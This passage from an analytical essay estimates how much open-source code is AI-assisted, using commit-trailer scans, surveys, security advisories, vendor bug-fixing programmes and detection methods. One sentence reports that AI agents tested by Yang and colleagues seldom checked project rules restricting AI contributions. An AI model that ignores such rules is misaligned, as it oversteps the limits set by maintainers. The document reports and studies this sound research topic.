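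The results on newcomers fit Robles and German's account. Most maintainers (71%) say AI makes it easier to start contributing, but 46% say new contributors now need more guidance and only 22% say they need less. AI helps people produce a first patch without teaching them how the project works, so maintainers have to teach them while also handling a longer queue.

### How contributors describe their own habits

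Contributors' answers were more reassuring. Carter reports that 61% say they review AI-assisted code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and only 5% say they do little or no review. These figures are hard to reconcile with a quarter of pull requests being slop, unless a few people send a great many of them or careless contributors did not answer the survey. Both are likely. Someone who sends hundreds of patches without reading them has little reason to spend twenty minutes on a survey about good practice, and those who did answer may have slightly overstated how careful they are.

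They were less consistent about disclosure. About one in five never mention that they used AI, according to Help Net Security, even though 80% of contributors told the Linux Foundation that it is important to know which model produced the code and what data it learned from. The one-in-five figure is probably too low for contributors in general, since people who hide their AI use may also hide it in a survey. It also can't be used directly as a disclosure rate for commits, because it is a share of people. One contributor who uses an agent every day and never mentions it can add more undeclared commits than dozens of occasional users.

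## Declared AI use across the most depended-on packages

Marks of AI use in a project's git history give a minimum for how much AI-assisted code it accepts, which contributors' accounts of their own habits can't show. The widest search for such marks in core dependencies is an August 2026 scan of 5,682 GitHub repositories, which is also the source of the figures for NuGet and go-git. It found marks on 17,279 of 589,798 non-merge commits in the year to 29 July 2026, a declared share of 2.93%. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

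### How the scan worked

The scan started with 8,605 packages, across sixteen registries, that ecosyste.ms treats as critical because so many other packages depend on them. Many share a repository and some are hosted outside GitHub, which left 5,707 GitHub repositories. Of these, 25 had disappeared or become private. Of the 5,682 that remained, 3,533 had at least one non-merge commit during the year, so more than a third had no new code from people or AI tools.

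An npm utility called base still lists a GitHub address that now leads to an unrelated blockchain project, also called Base. Following the link would have wrongly added 3,135 commits and 273 marks of AI use to the nine-year-old package's record. The scanner avoided this by comparing GitHub's permanent repository IDs.

It then checked every non-merge commit for four kinds of signal:

- a known AI agent's account as the author or committer
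- an AI tool in a Co-authored-by trailer
- an AI tool or model in an Assisted-by trailer
- an attribution line in a format that a particular tool is known to use

The first signal identifies agent-authored commits, and the other three identify AI-assisted ones. The scanner ignored tool names in the ordinary text of a commit message, so it would have missed a description like the one Torvalds wrote for his October patches. It also missed declarations in git notes, which are comments that git stores separately from the commit.

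### Most of the rise came by March

The monthly share passed 3% in February 2026 and 5% in March. It then stayed between 4.58% and 5.32% until the scan ended in July, so comparing only the first and last months would wrongly suggest steady growth. The number of repositories with at least one mark also grew, from 41 of the 1,734 with commits in August 2025 (2.4%) to 276 of 1,793 in July 2026 (15.4%).

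Nearly all the growth was in declared assistance, which rose from 0.08% of commits to 4.92%. The share of commits with an agent's account as author or committer began at 0.40%, peaked at 1.33% and ended at 0.41%. Over the year, 4,651 commits had an agent's account in one of those roles, and another 12,628 only declared assistance. GitHub Copilot's agent accounted for almost all of the 4,651, but it went from 745 commits in 85 repositories in March to 208 commits in 35 repositories in July.

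This doesn't mean that agents were writing less code by the summer. Copilot's cloud agent commits under its own account, but someone who runs Claude Code on a laptop normally commits the result under their own name, with Claude as co-author. The agent may have written every line in either case, so the split between agent-authored and AI-assisted commits depends largely on which product people use. The AI-assisted group probably includes many changes that an agent wrote entirely.

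Claude Code also accounts for the jump early in the year. Its co-author trailers appeared on 97 commits in December, 325 in January, 753 in February and 2,037 in March, and the number of repositories with them rose from 39 to 190. Over the same months Cursor, an AI code editor, went from 1 to 48, and Copilot's co-author trailers went from 1 to 2. The jump is more likely to come from more people using Claude Code than from contributors in general becoming more willing to disclose AI use, which should have raised the other tools' totals by more than a few dozen.

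The count more than tripled in January, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February, so the new models can't explain the whole rise. They may well have attracted users, though, and March was the first full month with both.

### A few repositories supply most of the marks

Of the 3,533 active repositories, 687 (19%) had at least one marked commit during the year. The top 10 repositories accounted for 40.8% of all marked commits, and the top 100 accounted for 84.9%. The other 587 repositories with marked commits averaged between four and five each.

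The 2.93% is a poor guide to any single dependency, because most packages on the list have no declared AI-assisted code and a few have a great deal. Without the marked commits from the top ten repositories, the overall share would be about 1.8%, so a maintainer of one of them could noticeably change the annual figure by turning off the trailer that marks AI-assisted commits.

The same caution applies to comparisons between registries. Nine of the sixteen had at least 30,000 commits:

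| Registry | Mainly used for | Commits | Marked share | Repositories | With agent instruction files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuGet | .NET | 41,523 | 6.84% | 74 | 40.5% |
| npm | JavaScript | 87,357 | 3.72% | 1,578 | 3.1% |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 40,889 | 3.59% | 670 | 6.1% |
| Conda | scientific software | 144,227 | 3.31% | 264 | 12.1% |
| Go | Go | 34,117 | 3.07% | 545 | 5.9% |
| PyPI | Python | 124,641 | 2.57% | 451 | 12.4% |
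| Cargo | Rust | 30,620 | 1.96% | 570 | 2.5% |
| Packagist | PHP | 37,267 | 1.73% | 547 | 10.2% |
| Maven | Java | 100,539 | 1.60% | 273 | 16.1% |

The commits in this table add up to more than the scan's total, so some repositories must appear under more than one registry. Python libraries available through both PyPI and Conda are an obvious case.

NuGet would drop from first place to last without its Microsoft-linked projects. The scan made this kind of adjustment only for NuGet, and a few busy repositories could also explain the other differences. Julia, a language for scientific computing, had the highest share of all sixteen at 7.47%, but that was 51 of 682 commits. These figures are too weak to show that Ruby programmers use AI more than Java programmers.

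### Instruction files

The last column of the table comes from a separate search for agents' instruction files. By late July 2026, 353 of the 5,682 repositories (6.21%) had at least one, up from about four (0.07%) in March 2025. AGENTS.md, a name that several tools recognise, appeared in 240 repositories, Claude Code's CLAUDE.md in 204 and instructions for GitHub Copilot in 84. Some repositories had more than one kind.

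These instruction files are a weak sign of how much AI-assisted code a project accepts. Of the 353 repositories with one, 125 had no marked commit all year, and of the 687 repositories with marked commits, 459 had no instruction file. Among the 228 repositories with both, 94 added their first surviving file before their first marked commit, 98 added it afterwards and 36 did both on the same day. Maven packages were more likely to have instruction files than packages in any other large registry except NuGet, yet they had the lowest share of marked commits.

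A project may also use an instruction file to limit AI contributions, so having one isn't the same as welcoming agents.

### One tool accounts for most declared use

The marked commits contained 231 differently worded tool names. Grouping them gives this picture:

| Declared tool or model | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 9,974 | 57.35% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,857 | 27.93% |
| Claude or Anthropic, no tool named | 1,135 | 6.53% |
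| Cursor | 773 | 4.44% |
| Codex | 236 | 1.36% |
| OpenAI or GPT, no tool named | 118 | 0.68% |
| OpenCode | 69 | 0.40% |
| Gemini or Google, no tool named | 70 | 0.40% |

The Copilot row seems to consist almost entirely of 4,613 commits by its cloud agent. Without those, Claude Code has nearly four-fifths of the mentions and Copilot about 2%. Many programmers know Copilot through its suggestions inside a code editor, but these hardly appear in the data.

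Claude Code adds a trailer to commits unless users turn it off, so tools that don't do this will look less common in the table than they are. It is also unclear which model wrote much of the code, because Copilot and Cursor let users choose between models from several companies, including Anthropic.

Claude Code trailers appeared in 190 critical repositories in March alone, so a systematic fault in the model behind them could enter many packages at once. The count doesn't show how likely this is. Different Claude versions may make different mistakes, and a fault would reach all 190 repositories only if the maintainers of each one missed it.

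### Why RedMonk found less than 1%

RedMonk examined fifteen important projects and found that less than 1% of their code in the first half of 2026 was "inarguably written by machines". The wider scan gives 4.13% for the same six months. The two counts use different methods and cover different projects, and the scan separated these two effects by running both sets of signals on both samples.

RedMonk's method recognised only agents' accounts and AI co-authors. The scan added Assisted-by trailers and tools' own attribution lines.

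| Sample, January to June 2026 | Commits | RedMonk's two signals | All four signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's fifteen projects | 17,323 | 94 (0.54%) | 182 (1.05%) |
| Critical repositories | 308,354 | 11,002 (3.57%) | 12,720 (4.13%) |

The extra signals add about half a percentage point in both samples. Changing the sample adds about three points with or without those signals, so the choice of projects explains most of the gap.

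The extra signals nearly double the count for RedMonk's own projects but add only about a sixth among the critical repositories. A search that looks only for co-authors and agent accounts can therefore miss nearly half of the declared use in one group of projects and very little in another, depending on which trailers people prefer. OpenSSL's policy, for example, requires the Assisted-by trailer, but it took effect only in June and could hardly have influenced these figures.

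RedMonk chose five small, five medium and five large projects, measuring size by number of contributors. It judged importance mainly by dependency data for the larger projects and by Debian's package popularity survey for the small ones. It favoured projects written in C so that all three groups would have a language in common, and left out any that had not been on GitHub for the whole period, which excluded the database PostgreSQL and the compression tool xz. Almost half of the fifteen had no marked commits. The five small projects together made fewer than a thousand commits, too few to compare with the other groups.

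C has no central registry like npm or PyPI, so a list based on registries will include few C projects and many smaller, newer and company-run packages, which probably use coding agents more readily. RedMonk's sample is a closer match for an old C library such as OpenSSL, although 94 marked commits in fifteen projects is very little to generalise from. The kernel is also old and written in C, and its declared share reached 10% while the project asked for a tag, so age and language evidently don't keep the figure low when a project asks contributors to disclose AI use.

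RedMonk argues that the true share can only be higher than its result. That is almost certainly right overall, but some marks overstate the AI's contribution, because an AI listed as co-author may have written only the commit message or a single comment. Both counts are shares of commits, so RedMonk claims more than its data support when it refers to the share of "code".

### Pull requests, commits and lines

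AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests listing agents such as Claude Code or Codex as co-authors rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The scan of critical packages found a lower share in May, with about 5% of commits marked.

AI World also describes its repositories, about a million of them, as critical, using a list from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. That is over 170 times as many repositories as in the scan, so most can't be core dependencies in any strict sense.

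The share of a project's pull requests that involve AI can be very different from the share of its commits that do. Suppose Ana opens a pull request with ten commits, eight written by her and two by her agent. AI is then involved in one out of one pull requests, but only two out of ten commits. If the agent's two commits correct one line each and Ana's add 800 lines, the agent's share of the changed lines is about 0.25%.

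The way a project merges changes also affects the count. Many projects "squash" a pull request, combining all its commits into one. Ana's change would then appear as one marked commit out of one, or as no marked commit if squashing removed the trailers. The scan leaves out merge commits, which prevents some double counting but can't undo the effect of squashing. Two projects with the same AI use can therefore have very different declared shares if only one of them squashes.

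Bun's million-line translation into Rust counts as one pull request, so it would barely change a monthly total. In dotnet/runtime, Copilot's agent produced about 11% of merged pull requests, but the lines it added equalled only 0.7% of the existing code. Either percentage could appear in a headline as the share of code that AI writes.

Pull requests also include work that maintainers reject. AI World reports, without giving numbers, that the ratio of rejected to accepted contributions has fallen, and takes this as a sign that the new contributions aren't necessarily worse. The ratio could also have fallen because more maintainers now use agents for their own pull requests, which are easier to get accepted than a stranger's.

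AI World calculates that agents would overtake people within a year if trends continued, but calls this seemingly unrealistic. The calculation relies on two months in which human-authored pull requests declined, and one of them was probably April, when activity dips every year. The share of marked commits in critical packages was also flat from March to July, which is another reason to doubt the projection.

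None of these counts covers lines of code, which would come closer to what most people mean by AI-written software. However, tests, generated files and tables of hardware definitions can dominate a line count. Counting the AI-written lines that remain in a package after a year would be more useful but harder.

### Marked commits behind security advisories

Monthly figures for security fixes run to September 2026, two months later than those in the scan of critical packages. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used all 35,774 security advisories in GitHub's database that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September. Advisories are public notices about flaws in particular packages. The paper searched the histories of 7,643 related repositories for commits with marks of AI use, then looked for advisories that cited those commits.

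The search produced 498 advisories. Two of the researchers checked the matches by hand and rejected 29 (about 6%), all because the search had matched human contributors named Devin, which is also the name of a coding agent. One of these contributors had worked on a repository with dozens of advisories.

Of the remaining 469 advisories, 448 cite a commit that credits an AI tool. The other 21 cite a commit that added an instruction or configuration file for an agent, which is much weaker evidence about who wrote the fix.

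Of the 469 advisories, two date from 2024, 36 from 2025 and 431 from 2026. Those from 2026 make up 4.1% of that year's reviewed advisories. The monthly share was between 1.8% and 3.7% from January to June and between 6.4% and 9.9% from July to September. These percentages include the few advisories with only an instruction or configuration file.

Declared AI use in this area was therefore still growing when it had levelled off in the critical packages. The kernel's tagged share also roughly doubled between July and October. The plateau in the scan may not have lasted, but both comparisons involve different projects, so they can't show whether it did.

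The 4.1% could be too low an estimate of declared AI use in security fixes because it is a share of all reviewed advisories, including those that cite no commit and so could never match. The search rules also omit the Assisted-by trailer. But some cited commits aren't the fix, which could make the estimate too high. They may contain a test, prepare a release or copy the repair into an older version, and Segal and colleagues did not sort these cases.

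The advisories also extend far beyond core dependencies, covering packages of any size in the registries GitHub supports. One project, OpenClaw, accounts for 629 of the advisories. Software that people mostly get outside those registries, such as the kernel or curl, is largely absent. The result suggests that AI-marked security fixes have become ordinary in packaged open-source software.

Claude appears in 306 of the 448 advisories with a credited tool, or 68%, close to its share in the critical packages. Copilot appears in 57 and Cursor in 42. Only four advisories involve an agent's own account, compared with more than a quarter of the marked commits in the critical packages. This may be partly because the researchers accepted only seven exact account names. Maintainers may also keep security fixes under their own names because somebody has to coordinate the release and answer for it.

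People seem to use AI for serious flaws as well as minor ones. Just over half of the 469 advisories have high or critical severity, about the same share as among other advisories published in the same months. The types of flaw differ more. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests, is about twice as common as in the other advisories. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code to run in another person's browser, is half as common. The researchers suspect these differences reflect the kinds of projects that adopted agents early.

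AI-marked fixes didn't reach GitHub's reviewed list any faster. Among advisories that projects published on GitHub, the median wait for review of those without an AI mark rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September. The AI-marked ones waited about as long. GitHub's automatic alerts to users of a vulnerable package depend on this review, so some users may hear of a fix weeks after it becomes public.

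### CodeMender, MDASH and Glasswing

Several AI companies now run programmes to find and fix flaws in open-source projects. Google's CodeMender is the clearest case of AI writing the patch. Help Net Security attributes 72 fixes to it, which predate most of the growth in declared AI use. iTnews' *Google DeepMind tackles software vulnerabilities with AI agent* reports that people reviewed the patches before submission.

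In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how it works for C and C++ code. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw, CodeMender receives the crash details and surrounding code, looks for the cause and writes a patch. Automated tests then check that the patch compiles, stops the crash and doesn't break anything else they cover. During the trial phase, a Google engineer also reads the patch before it goes to the maintainers with the bug report.

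Google checks each project's rules first and sends no patch if the project restricts AI code. The agents in Yang and colleagues' tests seldom checked the rules. Kilian and Ingram don't say how many patches the new system has produced or how many of them maintainers have merged.

Microsoft and GitHub ran a trial called Codename MDASH on six projects, including the image software ImageMagick and Netty, a Java networking library. Wolf and Cochran (2026) write in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the trial turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model did the first scan, GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out solutions. The manual checks took about two days per project.

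According to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, there were originally 9,791 candidates, so the 99 that reached a maintainer were about 1% of the total. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of them, and 14 of those fixes were in published releases.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models, has worked on a much larger scale. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compares Anthropic's published figures.

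| | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDASH, by 15 November 2026 | 9,791 | 99 | 55 |
| Glasswing, by 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | about 5,100 | 217 |

Maintainers have fixed 56% of the flaws reported from MDASH and about 4% of those from Glasswing. The Glasswing rate is based on 5,083 reported flaws, of which 217 are fixed and 4,866 are not publicly fixed. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to its public list but marked only 15 more as fixed.

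Human checking probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidates, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. One of ImageMagick's maintainers told the MDASH team that reading and understanding a report usually takes half an hour to an hour. At that rate, reading and understanding 5,000 reports would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours.

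The comparison isn't quite fair to Glasswing, though. All six MDASH projects had already received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, and sixteen or seventeen reports each is manageable. Maintainers may also have fixed Glasswing flaws without anyone updating Anthropic's list.

Neither 55 nor 217 is a count of AI-written patches. In MDASH, researchers devised the proposed solutions and the projects' maintainers made the fixes, possibly with their own AI tools.

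## Undeclared AI use and the range of the true share

Counts of AI-assisted commits depend on marks that tools or people leave, and much AI use leaves none. If a developer assigns a fix to GitHub's cloud agent, the agent commits under its own account. If she runs Claude Code on her laptop and lets it commit, she is the author and Claude is listed in a trailer in the commit message. If she accepts a suggestion in her code editor or copies a function from a chatbot, the commit looks like one she wrote without AI.

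Even the trailer is optional. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Much?* that Claude Code has a setting that turns off its marks in commits, and that users can disable other agents' marks too. One change to a settings file can remove the marks from every later commit.

### A census of 180 million repositories

For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million git repositories from GitHub and other sites. They searched snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 for four kinds of trace, and labelled 495 matches by hand to see how many were genuine.

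| Trace | Example | Genuine, October 2025 | Genuine, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | OpenHands | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | Claude Code's co-author trailer | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md | not checked | 92.0% |

Identifying agent commits by account produces no false positives but misses most of the activity. In the October 2025 snapshot, this method found 28,154 Claude Code commits. Searching the text of commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, so the account search alone found 3.3% of them. Both methods count declared use, and the counts for the kernel and the critical packages already include trailers, so multiplying those counts by thirty would be a mistake.

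The search patterns can also miss most of a tool's commits. The first pattern for Replit, a service that writes and hosts apps, matched four commits in the October snapshot. When Khosravani and Mockus added a trailer that Replit normally uses, they found 312,705. They probably noticed the mistake because the previous snapshot had hundreds of thousands of Replit commits, but the same mistake with a small tool could easily go unnoticed. Checking matches by hand shows how many are false, but not how many commits the pattern missed. Khosravani and Mockus therefore call their totals lower bounds.

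They also compared their commits with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 of these but left marks on only 843 commits, while Claude Code had opened 5,137 and left marks on 850,157 commits. Their explanation is that maintainers squash Codex's pull requests when merging them, which removes the agent's name, whereas Claude Code mostly commits directly. For the same reason, Codex's share of the marks in the critical packages, about 1%, may be far too low.

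### What Copilot and configuration files reveal

Copilot's instruction file appeared in 92,276 projects in the December 2024 snapshot, yet fewer than 0.5% of commits carried a mark of Copilot. Khosravani and Mockus conclude that Copilot is nearly invisible in commit history. That is true of the assistant inside the editor, but Copilot's cloud agent is the most visible agent in their census, with 1,127,201 commits across 85,739 projects by the October 2025 snapshot.

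It is debatable how much of the invisible editor use belongs in a count of AI-assisted commits. Often the assistant only finishes a line the programmer has begun, which OpenSSL's rule treats as trivial. But it can supply a forty-line function, which is a material part of most patches. Neither leaves a trace, so nobody can tell them apart afterwards.

Configuration files reveal some projects that commit marks miss, but they don't show whether anyone still uses the tool. By April 2026 there were 21,078 projects with a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of them also had at least one commit marked with Claude's name. The other 36.4% may have stopped using it, never started or turned the marks off. The proportion is similar in the critical packages, where about 35% of repositories with an agent instruction file had no marked commit all year.

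Robbes and colleagues also searched .gitignore files, which list files that git should leave out of a repository. If a project's .gitignore lists CLAUDE.md, somebody probably has that file on their own machine. In one sample, 12% of projects had such an entry but no agent file in the repository.

### Two studies of adoption

That sample comes from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Agentic Much?*. In the original study, they looked for agents' files, commits and pull requests in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026. By the end of May, their estimate was 31.63% to 38.23%.

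The follow-up covers 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and estimates adoption at 71.83% to 76.15%. To be included, projects needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code by early April. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that this favours people who produce code quickly with agents. A project counts as an adopter if it has a single trace of agent use, but about 41% of the new adopters had traces on more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21% of the older ones.

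The upper estimate allows for hidden use. Among the new projects, 7,680 had agent files or mentioned them in .gitignore, and 73% of these also had marked commits. Another 1,510 projects had marked commits but no such files. If 73% of all agent users without such files also have marked commits, there are about 2,060 of these users in total (1,510 / 0.73). The share of individual agent commits that are marked could be much lower than 73%, because a project needs only one marked commit to count towards that figure.

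Robbes and colleagues found their main evidence of hidden use when they compared the sizes of commits:

| Median lines added per commit | AI-assisted | Classed as human |
|---|---|---|
| Older projects | 30 | 10 |
| New projects | 42 | 29 |

AI-assisted commits are somewhat larger in the new projects than in older ones, but the supposedly human commits are nearly three times as large. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people working by hand suddenly started writing so much more. They suspect that many of these commits came from agents that someone had set not to mark their work, or from agents such as OpenCode that may not mark it at all, but they say this needs further study.

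I think many of these commits probably do involve undeclared AI use, but human commits might be larger in new projects even without AI, because a new project needs whole files and features while an old one mostly gets small repairs. A comparison with projects that were the same age in 2021, before coding agents, would largely settle this. The evidence is also less relevant to core dependencies, which are mostly old. The older projects' median of ten lines doesn't suggest hidden AI use, though it doesn't rule it out.

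If AI-assisted commits add two or three times as many lines as other commits, their share of new lines is larger than their share of commits.

### From the declared share to the true share

If nearly all marks are genuine, the calculation is simple:

```
true share = declared share / disclosure rate
```

For this purpose, a mark that gets lost counts as undeclared. That includes trailers that disappear when a project squashes a pull request.

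The declared shares are 10.2% for kernel 7.3 and 5.32% for the critical packages in July 2026. The disclosure rates in this table are invented, so the results are illustrations, not estimates:

| If the disclosure rate were | Kernel 7.3 | Critical packages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 51% | 27% |
| 10% | impossible | 53% |

The last row is impossible for the kernel because it would put the AI-assisted share above 100% of commits. If the tags were genuine, the kernel's disclosure rate must therefore have been at least 10.2%. The git history provides no other firm limit, and this one hardly narrows the range.

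There is also no reason to read across a single row, because the kernel and the critical packages may have different disclosure rates. Disclosure in the kernel depended on contributors knowing about a rule and following it, and according to Linux Stans, some who knew about it kept quiet for fear of a backlash. In the critical packages, many marks come from the trailer that Claude Code adds automatically. The disclosure rate there may be high for Claude Code and close to zero for editor completion, so it would also change when people switch tools.

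### Airlie's 90%

In July, Corbet asked on the kernel mailing list what people thought the actual use of LLMs was. Dave Airlie's guess at the October Summit is the closest thing to an answer. Linux Stans, paraphrasing the LWN report, gives it as "roughly 90 percent of contributors use LLMs now".

Airlie's guess of 90% is about people, so it could be right at very different disclosure rates. If 90% of the 3,021 developers in version 7.3 had AI help with exactly one commit each, about 14% of the 18,765 non-merge commits would be AI-assisted and the disclosure rate would be around 70%. If 90% of the commits were AI-assisted, the disclosure rate would be about 11%, barely above the minimum.

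Contributors can also use an LLM without getting any code from it. They may ask it to explain an unfamiliar subsystem, check a patch they wrote themselves or correct the English in a commit message. For example, Linux Stans reports that Torvalds had used an LLM on a separate project for months but first used one on the kernel only the week before the Summit. In September he was already using LLMs, though apparently not for the kernel.

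A much older survey has the same problem. Khosravani and Mockus cite a 2023 survey for GitHub in which 92% of 500 American developers said they used AI coding tools. Most of the agents in Khosravani and Mockus's census appeared two years later, so many of those developers must have meant editor completion. The figure may also be too high, since GitHub sells such a tool and people may exaggerate how modern their habits are. Even an accurate 92% would be little help in estimating the share of commits.

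Airlie also mainly sees graphics drivers, where large hardware companies do much of the work and may well give their employees AI tools. His figure could well be about right for the people he deals with, but we can't use it to place the whole kernel within the table's range.

### Marks that overstate AI use

Some errors make the declared share too high. A search for the name Claude can match a person instead of the model, and an early pattern for Codex matched commits that mentioned something else called "codex". In the hand check of the April 2026 snapshot, about one in ten matches on commit messages was false. If the same were true of all the marks in the critical packages, their declared share would fall from 5.32% to about 4.8%. The error rate there is probably lower, because the scan of those packages covered far fewer tools' names and checked whether they referred to people.

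Genuine marks can also overstate AI's contribution, for example when an LLM only translated the commit message. A coding agent may add its usual trailer when it commits code that someone wrote by hand. The agent may also have written a first version that a person then largely replaced. In dotnet/runtime, maintainers added their own commits to about half of the Copilot agent's merged pull requests.

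Khosravani and Mockus classed 139 of 146 genuine matches on commit messages as primarily the agent's work and the other 7 as human commits with an AI co-author. But they counted commits that an agent had merely formatted as the agent's work, and a commit message can't show who wrote each line. They caution that the matches show only that an agent "touched" the commit, so I would not conclude that agents wrote 95% of the marked code.

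Correcting for these errors means multiplying the declared share by the fraction of marks that stand for material AI help. If that fraction is 80% in the kernel and the disclosure rate is 50%, the true share is 10.2% × 0.8 / 0.5, or about 16% instead of 20%. Even if half the marks stood for trivial help, the declared share would fall by only about five percentage points, while a disclosure rate of 20% would add about forty. Undeclared use is therefore a much larger source of uncertainty, unless disclosure was already very good.

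### Can classifiers find undeclared AI code?

A classifier that recognised AI code by its style could work without marks, and Khosravani and Mockus mention several attempts to build one. In 2023 Xianjun Yang and colleagues studied detection by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the code. AI code tends to have lower perplexity because it follows patterns to which models assign a high probability. It also tends to be more uniform in style and to repeat the same sequences. In 2025 Xin Yin and colleagues trained a detector on subtly modified AI code so that it would be less likely to miss AI code with small edits.

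Small edits are routine in core projects, and many AI-driven kernel fixes are only a few lines long, which gives a classifier very little code to analyze. Kernel patches also have to follow a common style and often change during review, so some traces of the model's style will disappear before the code is merged.

Even a fairly good classifier would cause problems if maintainers used it on individual patches. Suppose 200 of 1,000 commits are AI-assisted, and the classifier detects 80% of those but also flags 10% of the human-written ones. It would flag 160 AI-assisted commits and 80 human-written ones, so a third of the flagged commits would be human-written. Vlastimil Babka pointed out in the July thread that Corbet took part in that honest contributors would have no way to disprove an accusation and dishonest ones could simply deny it.

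Estimating a project's overall share is more promising, because researchers can correct for false alarms if they know how often they occur. Here the classifier flags 24% of all commits, and correcting for its errors gives the true share, 20%. But if the researchers wrongly believed that it flagged 5% of human commits, they would estimate 25%, and if they believed it flagged 15%, they would estimate 14%.

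Researchers could measure the classifier's false-alarm rate on kernel commits from before 2020, which people certainly wrote without an LLM. The detection rate is harder to measure because researchers would have to test the classifier on declared AI commits, and contributors who hide their AI use may edit the code more heavily or use different tools. If so, the classifier would miss a larger share of undeclared AI commits than the test suggests, and the estimate of AI use would be too low. The classifier would also need new tests whenever a widely used model changed.

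None of the counts of critical packages or kernel commits uses such a classifier. Khosravani and Mockus could cover 180 million repositories partly because they didn't have to analyse the code. A style classifier might eventually give a rough figure for one large project, but I doubt it could do so for thousands of small libraries with a few commits each.

For a single project, it would be easier to draw a few hundred commits at random and ask their authors, anonymously, whether AI had written a material part and whether they had declared it. With 400 honest answers, the margin of error for the true share would be at most about five percentage points. The disclosure rate would be less precise, since only the AI-assisted commits count towards it. Some authors would refuse or lie, but they would have less reason to than in a review. Kernel 7.3 would be a good release to try this on, because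 the tag was still in force for that cycle and most authors should remember how they wrote their patches.
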